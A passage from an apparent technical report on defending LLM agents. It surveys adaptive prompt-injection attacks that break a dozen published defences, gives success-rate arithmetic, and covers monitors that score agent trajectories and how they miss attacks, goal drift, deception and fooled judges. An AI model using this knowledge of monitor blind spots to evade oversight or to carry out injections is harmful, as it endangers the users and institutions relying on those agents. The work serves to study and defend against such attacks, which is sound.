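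In medicine, too, most studies deal with classifiers, mainly those that read scans. *Advancing Diagnostic Performance and Clinical Usability of Neural Networks via Adversarial Training and Dual Batch Normalization* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained on altered X-ray, CT and MRI images. With a suitable design, the networks kept their diagnostic accuracy, and radiologists found the image regions behind the networks' decisions more meaningful. An altered pixel is a different threat from an instruction hidden in a referral letter, so these results provide little evidence about the hospital agent.

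Few published studies train a payment agent or a medication-ordering agent on attacks from its own field. The nearest evidence comes from agents that received general training and were then tested on simulated tasks in these fields. AgentDojo includes banking, and DTaP includes medical diagnosis. In one DTaP case, the agents encountered a planted instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The agent trained with Meta-SecAlign followed it, while the one trained with SecPO gave the correct diagnosis, haemorrhoids.

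## Testing the trained agent against attackers who adapt

A trained agent's apparent security depends heavily on who attacks it. As the previous section described, Meta-SecAlign's training hardly helped Qwen3.6-27B against an adaptive attack with 800 attempts at each AgentDojo case. The attack succeeded in 78.8% of cases, compared with 81.3% without the training.

A static attack, written without regard to how the defended system responds, gives the opposite impression. When Chen and colleagues ran AgentDojo's static attack on the same two models, it succeeded in 26.9% of cases without the training and 2.2% with it, a reduction of about nine-tenths.

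### Why a static score is weak evidence

The min-max objective in the previous section concerns the most damaging attack on each input, but a static test measures the damage from only one attack or a handful. An adaptive attacker can start with the same attacks and then try others, so the static score sets a lower bound on the attacker's success rate but no upper bound.

The true rate can be far above this lower bound. Benchmark attacks are public, and a developer who trains on attack templates will probably include some that resemble them. An injection that worked on one model may also fail on another simply because the second model responds to different phrasings. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, while an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

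The two tests of Meta-SecAlign also differ in size and in the number of attempts allowed. The static test covers 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal and allows one attempt at each, while the adaptive test covers 80 of these pairings. Most of the attacker's gain still comes from changing the text. Sending the static text 800 times would probably add little, because one attempt already shows how the model responds to it.

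### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Ten target prompt injection, and two target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make the model do something its developer forbids. For most of the 12, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search by a language model that revises its own attempts, and people. They found gradient methods unreliable on text and used them against only one defence. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the best result an automated attack achieved against each defence on any of the models tested.

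| Type of defence | Defence | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 100% |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
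| Filter that screens text | Protect AI Detector | Search | 94% |
| | PromptGuard | Search | 99% |
| | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | Search | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The rows show that the problem affects more than one design, but they can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different benchmarks and models.

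Meta-SecAlign's training slowed the attacker down. The search needed a median of 14 attempts to break the undefended Llama-3.3-70B and 37 to break the trained version. The training would have looked much more effective in a test that stopped at 20 attempts than in one that ran to 800.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that only training which keeps generating new attacks against the current model has produced real robustness. SecPO's later results only partly support this, because the Qwen model was trained on a fixed set of recorded attacks and still held the same kind of search to an 8.8% success rate. Strong recorded attacks and a better loss can evidently provide much of the robustness, even without generating new attacks during training.

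The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their injection. Nobody told them which defence was running, or whether there was one. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with 800 attempts per scenario.

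This comparison favours the participants because up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. A skilled individual and a good search therefore perform about equally well, and a crowd does better than either, presumably because its members try different attacks.

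One objection is that these attackers had more information than a real attacker would. The search used the agent's full output and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence score. A thief who emails an invoice to a stranger's bank agent sees neither, but he may not need to if he can download the model, or open an account at the same bank and practice on his own agent. The objection is stronger for a hospital agent that outsiders can't use.

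The study also left out fixed-plan defences such as CaMeL. In most of the chosen scenarios an injection can't change the plan, so the search would have failed by design. The high success rates therefore don't apply to those defences.

Some models have become more resistant to adaptive attacks since 2025, but a newer or more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In tests that Chen and colleagues ran with the same kind of search and 800 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 90% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% against GPT-5.5.

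### Adaptive attackers also differ in strength

A developer could test against an adaptive attacker and still underestimate the risk if that attacker is weak. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, an automated attack based on reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 21.88% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, on which template attacks failed completely. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of cases against the same model. AutoInject used a far smaller attacking model and made 260 attempts per case, compared with 800 for the search, and the two test sets may differ in difficulty. Even so, a developer who had run only AutoInject would have measured less than a quarter of the stronger attack's success rate.

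He and colleagues separate two abilities that are often both called "adaptive": revising attempts in response to what the agent does, and knowing how the defence works. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of the defence and in 95% with one. In PIPETTE's own tests, the searches revised their attempts but had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so the attack success rates of 0% to 10% might be higher for an informed attacker.

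### The Go-playing programs

Developers naturally respond to a successful attack by adding it to the training set. The board game Go provides an earlier test of this response under conditions that favour the defender, because the rules are fixed, a program can play millions of training games, and the winner is always clear.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won most of its games by steering KataGo into an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudged. It was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

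*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then examined defences, including versions of KataGo trained on the troublesome positions or through repeated rounds against adversarial opponents. These versions resisted the opponents they had met in training but lost to newly trained ones. Many of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so the retrained programs had not learned to resist that kind of attack in general. An agent that passes a test made up of the attacks it trained on may likewise fail against new ones.

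### A test protocol

The test attacks should differ from the training attacks in method as well as wording. SecPO used one search method in training, and its researchers tested it with two others and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They also tried adaptive injections written into images. With 1,600 attempts, the image attacks never succeeded against the SecPO model in any of three kinds of attack, but they succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 77% to 100% of cases. The protection from training on text alone had carried over to images. However, the text attackers in training and testing were all language models, which may share tendencies that a human attacker doesn't have, so it is worth adding human attackers to the test.

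The tester should tell the attacker how the defence works and state the number of attempts allowed. Nasr and colleagues ask companies to give human testers full details of every defence. They ask academic researchers to try to break their own defences by hand and to publish code that lets others try easily. They also argue against tight limits on the attacker's computing power, since a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in any useful sense.

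Testers must report utility alongside attack success, for the reasons given in the first section, and measure both on the same configuration. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate in the table of 12 defences, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with it, compared with 74% without. Testers should also record how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack. On Qwen3.6-27B under the stronger search, this figure fell from 97.5% without PIPETTE to 90% with it, a loss of three tasks in 40, while the number of successful attacks fell by 26.

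Finally, the tester needs a reliable way to decide whether an attack succeeded. SEP, the instruction-following test from the previous section, gives each planted instruction a "witness" word that should appear in the output only if the model obeyed. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that simple word matching had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. Often the witness word had appeared only inside a longer word, as "cat" does in "indicate".

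An error rate of 6.5% per output matters more in an adaptive test than in a static one, because the attacker produces hundreds of outputs per case and one false match marks the case as broken. To avoid this, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the word appeared and three language models, each asked three times, all agreed that the model had obeyed. This rule made no errors on the 1,024 outputs.

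When a language model judges whether attacks succeed, an attacker can learn to fool it. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model got a high score through repetition alone, without achieving anything that mattered, so the researchers checked all successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo avoids much of this problem by using code to check results, but the competition's organisers still found cases that the code had judged wrongly, and human judges had to settle appeals.

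### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 800, this is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 55% |
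| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 800 attempts below 5%, the agent would have to resist all but about one attempt in 16,000. In the competition, participants beat the challenge that combined GPT-5 Mini, at its medium reasoning setting, with Prompt Sandwiching, even though only 0.2% of submissions succeeded.

An attacker can spread the attempts across many victims. A thief who sends one poisoned invoice to each of 800 customers has the same 55% chance of robbing at least one of them, and no customer sees repeated attempts.

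Real attempts are not independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and becomes more likely to succeed later. Some cases may also be impossible to break, however many attempts are made. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts. The formula therefore can't convert a rate measured at 10 attempts into a rate at 800, which has to be measured by testing with 800 attempts.

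### How many cases a test needs

The number of attempts per case is separate from the number of cases. Suppose an attacker fails in all *n* cases of a test. If his true success rate is *r*, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 cases, *r* is about 7%, and for 80 it is 3.7%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs 299 cases without a successful attack.

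He and colleagues tested PIPETTE on 40 cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker of their two searches never succeeded, though its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. It had succeeded in only three cases against the undefended model, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The result on Qwen3.6-27B is much stronger evidence, because the better search's successes fell from 28 to two. The defence plainly works against this attacker, but with two successes in 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining success rate is about 0.6% to 17%.

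SecPO's seven successes in 80 cases give an interval of about 4% to 17%, which lies almost entirely inside PIPETTE's. Even if the two tests had used the same attacker and budget, they could not have shown which defence is better.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the cases are not independent. SecPO's 80 cases combine only 16 user tasks with 14 attacker goals, so a single weakness or strength can decide several cases. None of the 80 comes from AgentDojo's banking tasks, which Nasr and colleagues left out of the original set as less realistic. PIPETTE's test included ten banking cases, but even if all ten attacks failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%. Neither test therefore provides much evidence about the bank agent.

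Larger tests need not be expensive. Chen and colleagues published a version of the search that uses cheaper models, and they estimate that running all 80 cases costs under $200, even if every case uses all 800 of its attempts. At that rate, 299 cases would cost about $750. The cheaper attacker may be weaker, so a developer could use it for the large sample and run the original on a subset.

### What a pass establishes

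This kind of test can prove that an agent is vulnerable, since one verified success is enough, but a pass shows only that particular attackers with a stated budget failed on particular tasks. For SecPO's Qwen model, the results support only the claim that an automated search with 800 attempts succeeded in 8.8% of 80 office, travel and messaging cases, with a margin of error that extends to about 17%.

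The claim also holds only for the system as tested. Chen and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning in both training and testing, so the same model with reasoning switched on needs its own test. A new version of the model, or the same version with an additional tool, needs one too. A pass becomes weaker evidence over time, as attackers develop methods that the test didn't include. And because every test case involves an attack, the test provides no evidence about faults that occur without one, such as a misread invoice.

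A pass still gives the designers of the other safeguards an attack success rate to plan with, and they should use the upper end of its interval. If SecPO's rate carried over to invoices, and persistent attackers targeted 1,000 of them, the best estimate would be 88 wrong payments. The upper end would be 170, so the detector and the staff who answer its alarms should be able to handle that many.

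## Building a detector for abnormal behaviour

By the cautious estimate at the end of the previous section, persistent attackers might cause up to 170 wrong payments per 1,000 poisoned invoices even after good training. Faults such as misread invoices add to these. An anomaly detector has to catch wrong payments while the agent runs, and its builder has to choose what to watch and how to turn it into a score.

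An anomaly exists only relative to some notion of normal, as Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025) explain in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*. Some anomalies stand out by themselves, like a £50,000 transfer from an account that normally pays household bills. Others are unusual only in context, like an adult's dose ordered for a small child. A third kind consists of groups of normal-looking events, like 40 payments of £200 to a new payee in one night. A detector that scores each action on its own can find the £50,000 transfer but not the child's dose or the 40 payments, so the builder must decide early how much context to keep.

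### What to watch

Most research concentrates on inputs. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. About 66% of the papers dealt with attacks through the input, and 4.7% with the agent's actions, such as misuse of tools. The reviewers found several established ways to detect prompt injection, few to detect tool manipulation, and none to detect an agent escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code.

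Screening inputs can't reveal a fault that starts inside the agent. If the bank agent misreads a correct invoice, the invoice will still look normal. An agent can also recognise a strange input and still respond badly, as the Waymo car in San Antonio did when it detected the flood and drove into it.

Tool calls show more of what the agent is doing. Each call has metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, and content, meaning the values the agent sends and the text that comes back. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared the two using the same kind of detector. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with content. Guessing gives 0.5. Most of the attacks changed the values or the responses but not the choice of tool. A theft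 through the bank agent also leaves the choice of tool unchanged, because the agent calls the transfer function whether it pays the builder or the thief.

Even with call content, the detector found only 37% of the attacks that altered only the values sent, compared with 87% of those that altered both values and responses. One different account number hardly changes a numerical summary of the whole call, but a simple check against the customer's list of past payees would reveal it.

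The agent's trajectory can also be incomplete. If the bank agent writes a script that makes five transfers, its trajectory might show only that it ran a script. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes monitoring from outside the agent's process, which captures the actions of such helper scripts.

Checking an agent's effects on its environment, such as a changed balance or a new medication order, reveals errors whatever their cause, but often late. In a benchmark of puzzle-solving agents, *MAADBench* (2026) found that early mistakes in reading a clue often appeared later as wrong updates to the shared state. Checking those updates would catch many errors but not show where they began. For an instant payment, the system would also have to delay the effect until the check is complete, as Hempel and colleagues' monitor does.

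Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, can give earlier warning. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) cites work in which small classifiers detected concealed deception from these numbers, and other work that predicted eventual failure from the first round of a task. Using this signal requires access to the model's weights, so a bank that rents a closed model over the internet can't use it.

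| Signal | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An instruction planted in an invoice; a flooded road unlike the training images | A correct invoice that the agent misreads |
| Tool calls | A laboratory lookup that the hospital agent skipped; a transfer to an unknown payee | Transfers inside a helper script; a plausible but wrong dose |
| Internal activations | Deception or a coming failure, before the agent acts | A false laboratory value that the model has no reason to doubt |
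| Effects | A wrong balance; a duplicate drug order; a taxi moving when it should stand still | A drug order that the agent should have placed and didn't |

### Distance and prediction error

The simplest score is a distance. The builder records normal runs, turns each step into numbers, and measures how far a new step lies from the average. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the normal spread of each number and for the way the numbers vary together:

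D = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here x is the new case, μ is the average of the normal cases, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which contains information about their spreads and correlations. Suppose that body weight and dose have a correlation of 0.9 in the hospital's records. A patient whose weight and dose are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of about 1.5. A patient who gets the same dose but whose weight is 1.5 standard deviations below average has a distance of about 6.7, because that combination is rare even though neither value is rare by itself. Another method is to fit a probability distribution to the normal data and flag cases with low likelihood. For bell-shaped data, the two methods rank cases identically.

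A distance ignores what happened in earlier steps unless the builder includes it among the numbers. A prediction score uses it directly. A model fitted to normal runs predicts the next step, and the size of its error, q, measures surprise. Because small surprises can add up to a failure, Dubey accumulates them:

S(now) = max[ 0, S(before) + z(q) − κ ]

The function z measures the error relative to normal errors, and κ allows for ordinary variation. If z is 1 at every step and κ is 0.5, S grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 3 after six steps. A detector that required z to reach 3 in a single step would never raise an alarm.

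Dubey tested both scores on live runs of small agents with injected failures. The prediction score detected nine percentage points more failures than the distance score when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points more when nine or more remained. A taxi agent with a second to react would gain little from using the prediction score instead, but a hospital agent that spends 30 steps on a patient's record might gain a lot.

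Of 1,002 injected failures, the two scores together missed 300. Both are poor at detecting bad content in a normal-looking step. Depending on the set of agents, the prediction monitor caught 48% to 100% of endless loops but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Neither score detects a wrong number in the correct format. If the agent's goal drifts slowly enough, each step also looks like a natural continuation of the one before, and every monitor that scored surprise step by step missed this drift.

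Injected failures may also be easier to detect than natural ones. In 30 runs without injection, 11 failed. Three of these contained invented figures, and the monitors caught only one. Seven others stopped without giving an answer. The monitors missed all seven, although a five-line program caught every one.

### Reconstruction error and Trajectory Guard

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Trained only on normal runs, it rebuilds similar runs well, so a large error suggests an anomaly.

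In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried ordinary anomaly detection on text embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Advani averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and gave the average to three standard detectors: an autoencoder, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around normal data) and an isolation forest (which measures how easily random splits separate a case from the rest). Their F1 scores were 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53, respectively. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of anomalies found, and its maximum is 1. Flagging every run would have scored about 0.63 on this test set, higher than both the support vector machine and the isolation forest.

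Averaging over the steps of a run hides a single abnormal step. If one step in ten lies 5 units from where it should be, the average moves by only 0.5, and normal runs on different tasks can easily differ by more. The average also ignores the order of the steps, so it stays the same if they are rearranged into an absurd order.

Trajectory Guard keeps the order. One network turns the user's task into 128 numbers. Another reads the agent's steps one after the other, compresses them into 128 numbers and rebuilds the sequence. Training minimises a sum of two losses:

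L = max[ 0, d(task, its own run) − d(task, another run) + 1 ] + 0.5 × reconstruction error

Here d is the distance between two sets of 128 numbers. The first term reaches zero when a task is at least 1 closer to its own run than to another task's run, so it trains the model to recognise a plan that doesn't fit the task. The reconstruction term concerns whether the steps form a coherent sequence. F1 on validation data was 0.82 with the first term alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction term alone and 0.92 with both.

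The training data were 5,752 normal runs from customer-service tasks in banking, telecoms and other businesses, and from everyday tool use. For the main test, GPT-5 made 836 anomalies by inserting one to three bad steps into normal runs. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone contracts also searches for new apps and checks when the towers are due for maintenance. Advani added 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 184 failures from Who&When, a collection of logs from systems with several agents. The comparison included four language models acting as judges.

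| Detector | F1, GPT-5's anomalies | Recall, RAS-Eval | Recall, Who&When | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 86% | 92% | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 91% | 100% | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 96% | 79% | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.85 | 90% | 100% | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 76% | 88% | 892 ms |

Trajectory Guard roughly matched the better judges on the synthetic anomalies and was at least 17 times as fast. Even on an ordinary processor, it took only 161 ms. Its precision and recall imply false alarms on about 5% of normal runs overall, and on nearly 10% of the customer-service runs, which most resemble the bank agent's work. It also did worse on longer runs, with F1 falling from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more. Advani attributes this drop to compressing every run into 128 numbers.

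The RAS-Eval and Who&When figures are weak evidence because the test sets used contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have found 100% of the failures. Trajectory Guard might also have flagged some runs only because they came from unfamiliar software. RAS-Eval itself does include normal runs, and Zavrak used 605 of them, so it would be easy to test how often Trajectory Guard flags normal runs by mistake.

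### Classifiers trained on failures, and TrajAD

A builder who has examples of failures can train a classifier to distinguish them from normal runs. Zavrak trained several on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked RAS-Eval runs. The best, an ensemble of decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975 using the average and highest value of each embedding dimension across the run.

This qualifies Advani's result. Averaged embeddings can contain enough information to detect an attack, but a detector trained only on normal runs cannot learn which differences matter. Labels supply that information, and the highest values may also preserve a trace of a single odd step. However, all the attacks targeted one model, while the normal runs came from eight, so part of the score may come from the classifier recognising that model's writing style.

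Zavrak's classifier runs after the agent has finished, so it is better suited to auditing than to preventing a payment. It also needs a fair number of labels. With one type of neural network, AUROC was 0.94 with all the labels and 0.80 with a tenth of them. Scores also depend on how the data is split. A metadata detector scored 0.90 when training and test runs shared tasks but 0.64 on new tasks, apparently because it had memorised which tools went with which tasks.

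Labelled failures are scarce, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, manufactured them. They took successful runs from an existing collection covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks. A program picked a step, usually in the middle of the run, and damaged it in one of three ways:

- A task failure, in which the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool.
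- An inefficiency, in which the agent completes the task but takes pointless extra steps.
- An unwarranted continuation, in which the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

A language model then wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the damaged step. Because the program had chosen the step, it could label the error's location automatically. This produced 31,742 anomalies, each paired with its original run. People checked a sample of 500 and agreed with 96.2% of the labels for anomaly type and 94.5% of those for location.

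The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to read a run, give a verdict and identify the first wrong step. They compared it with four models without this training. A location counted as correct only if the model gave the right step and its description of the error resembled the true one. Without the description requirement, models could score about 71.5% on location, often by guessing the step without finding the error.

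| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Location improves much more than detection does, and the system needs the right location if it is to return to the last good step instead of starting again. TrajAD still gives the wrong location almost half the time. More training data helped up to 50,000 runs, where F1 peaked at 85.3% and correct location at 61.0%, but the full set gave lower scores.

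Liu and colleagues conclude that larger general-purpose models don't solve the problem, but their evidence is weak because the largest model they tried has eight billion parameters. In Advani's test, commercial models did well without special training, although the anomalies there may have been easier to notice. The TrajAD tests also used completed runs, whereas Liu and colleagues propose checking an agent at regular intervals as it works, when a detector has less information. The main results include neither the delay before an alarm nor the running time.

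### A language model as judge

A judge needs no training data. The builder writes instructions describing acceptable behaviour and asks a language model to read the run and decide whether something has gone wrong. This makes a judge the easiest detector to set up, but usually the slowest to run.

The times of half a second to a second in Advani's table are for one call per run. Judging every step multiplies that time, as does checking for several kinds of failure separately. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a set of such checks built on GPT-4o. The slowest, which looks for steps repeated in a loop, took about 85 seconds. The number of calls affected the running time more than the length of the text did, so merging several questions into one call would probably save the most time.

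Dubey tested a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of normal cases. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had abandoned its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted data. On the same set of runs, the prediction monitor caught all of the corrupted-data cases. A builder could therefore use the prediction monitor, which is cheap to run, at every step and call the judge for a second opinion. However, if the judge checks only the runs that the monitor flags, it can't catch failures that the monitor missed. Poisoned text can also mislead a judge that reads it, as noted in the first section.

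The methods differ widely in what they need:

| Method | Data | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or prediction error (Dubey) | At least 15 normal runs from the same agent and set-up | Under 1 ms per step |
| Reconstruction error (Advani) | 5,752 normal runs | 32 ms per run |
| Trained classifier (Zavrak) | 605 normal and 3,797 attacked runs, before setting some aside for testing | Until the run ends |
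| Trained language model (Liu and colleagues) | About 57,000 runs, half of them anomalous | Not reported |
| Language model as judge (Advani) | None | 557 to 892 ms per run |

All these detectors monitor agents, but they were tested in benchmarks and experiments, not in a working hospital, bank or taxi service. A bank's fraud score monitors payments, so it could catch a theft by an agent even if it wasn't built for agents. A detector that flags scans from hospitals with unfamiliar imaging procedures protects a predictive model, and its accuracy is little guide to how well it would monitor an agent that orders drugs. For driving, Advani cites an autoencoder that scores the paths of vehicles, which might detect a swerve but doesn't examine the plan behind it.

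### Checks that need no score

Some failures break a rule that the builder can write down. Dubey tried three checks for such failures. The first uses the tool results the agent received to recalculate any total the agent reports. The second checks whether the agent made every tool call the task requires. The third checks whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce.

On the same runs, checking the totals caught 60% of failures, and also checking for the required calls raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 normal runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs is better evidence. In that set, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The tasks were simple, with known steps and simulated tools, which suits checks of this kind.

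The hospital agent has at least one task of the same type. In nine runs, Ghafouri's agents skipped the laboratory lookup. A detector with a list of required calls would have caught this, but one that checked only effects would have missed it because the resulting medical record was correct.

### What normal data can't settle

Detectors that use distance, prediction or reconstruction scores learn from normal data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this can work. Ideally, a detector given more normal data would get closer to the best possible detector, whatever the abnormal cases are. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no method can achieve this in general.

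One obstacle is that normal and abnormal cases can look alike. A payment of £1,200 to a new payee could be a builder's bill or a theft. The best decision depends on how often thieves make such payments, which can't be estimated from normal data because it contains no thefts.

A detector can still make mistakes even if normal and abnormal behaviour never overlap. Suppose a bank's records contain honest payments up to £1,000 and above £1,300, but none in between. Honest customers may sometimes pay £1,150, though none has done so yet, or only thieves may pay that amount. Both possibilities fit the records equally well, so the detector must treat a £1,150 payment the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one. More records would narrow this gap, but no finite number can close every possible gap.

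*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the detector can work if we also assume that every abnormal case lies more than some known distance from all normal ones. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a recorded normal case and flag the rest. It never accepts an abnormal case, and its false alarms become rarer as more normal cases are recorded. If the normal cases also occupy a region of limited size, the builder can calculate in advance how many records are enough.

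Gross faults may satisfy this assumption, since a tenfold overdose is usually far from the doses in the records. An intelligent attacker will try to violate it by making the theft look like a normal payment. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work in every situation.

### Unusual and harmful

Even a perfect detector of unusual behaviour would miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones. A standard dose ordered for the wrong patient can look ordinary, while a customer buying a house makes the largest payment of her life to someone she has never paid before. Crossing a solid line to get round a crashed lorry is unusual for a taxi, but it may be the right thing to do.

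Results from Dubey's prediction monitor give some idea of how much abnormal behaviour differs from unsafe behaviour. The monitor flagged 31% of the unsafe runs in ATBench, a set of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. It caught about half of those in which the agent used more access than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. In TrajAD's training set, about a third of the anomalies are inefficiencies in tasks that the agent completed, such as a household agent cleaning the same object twice. Flagging these might save computing time, but the extra alarms would distract someone monitoring for harm, such as a pharmacist watching for overdoses.

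Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar therefore treat interpretation as a separate step after detection, in which someone uses past records and knowledge of the field to distinguish harmless oddities from serious problems. The builder can do part of this work in advance by grading actions according to the damage they could do, as Ghafouri did for medication errors, and applying a stricter standard to a potassium order than to a request for an old letter. The next section covers how strict to be and how many alarms the staff can handle.

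Choosing normal data needs the same care, because harmful behaviour can be common. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a model of normal behaviour trained on 21,143 successful runs. Success is a convenient filter, but Ghafouri's grader also passed the nine runs without a laboratory lookup. If the training data includes enough runs like those, the detector will treat skipping the lookup as normal. Running fixed checks on the data first would remove at least the violations that someone has written a check for.

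## Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more failures but also flags more normal runs. When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Rare failures

Suppose the bank agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, and 57 of them involve a poisoned invoice. If the agent obeys 8.8% of the injections, as the SecPO-trained model did under a persistent attacker, about five sessions are compromised. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 4.5 of them on an average day. It also flags about 100 of the 9,995 normal sessions, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

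This detector gives the right verdict on 99% of sessions, which sounds impressive until one notices that a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.95%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is more useful here:

precision = dπ / [ dπ + f(1 − π) ]

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of runs that fail. Raising d hardly helps the bank, because catching all five compromised sessions would raise precision to only 4.8%. The false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.045% for half of the alarms to be real.

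Good adversarial training makes this harder. An untrained agent that obeyed 81.3% of the injections would have 46 compromised sessions a day, and about 30% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The trained agent is far safer, but an even larger share of the alarms its staff answer are false.

Published precision figures usually come from test sets with high failure rates. Advani chose Trajectory Guard's threshold to maximise F1 on data that was half anomalous, so it would suit a bank only if about half of its sessions were compromised. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a detector on simulated airline and retail agents that failed 87% of their tasks, then calculates its precision at lower failure rates. *StepShield* (2026) compares a language model judge with a guard that looks for fixed patterns, on a test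 set in which 8.1% of runs were rogue. The last three columns of the table below apply the formula to all four detectors.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision in its own test | If 5% of runs fail | If 1% fail | If 0.05% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | 63% | 10% | 98% | 25% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 5% | 94% | 49% | 16% | 0.9% |
| *StepShield*, judge | 95% | 5.6% | 60% | 47% | 15% | 0.8% |
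| *StepShield*, pattern guard | 86% | 78% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |

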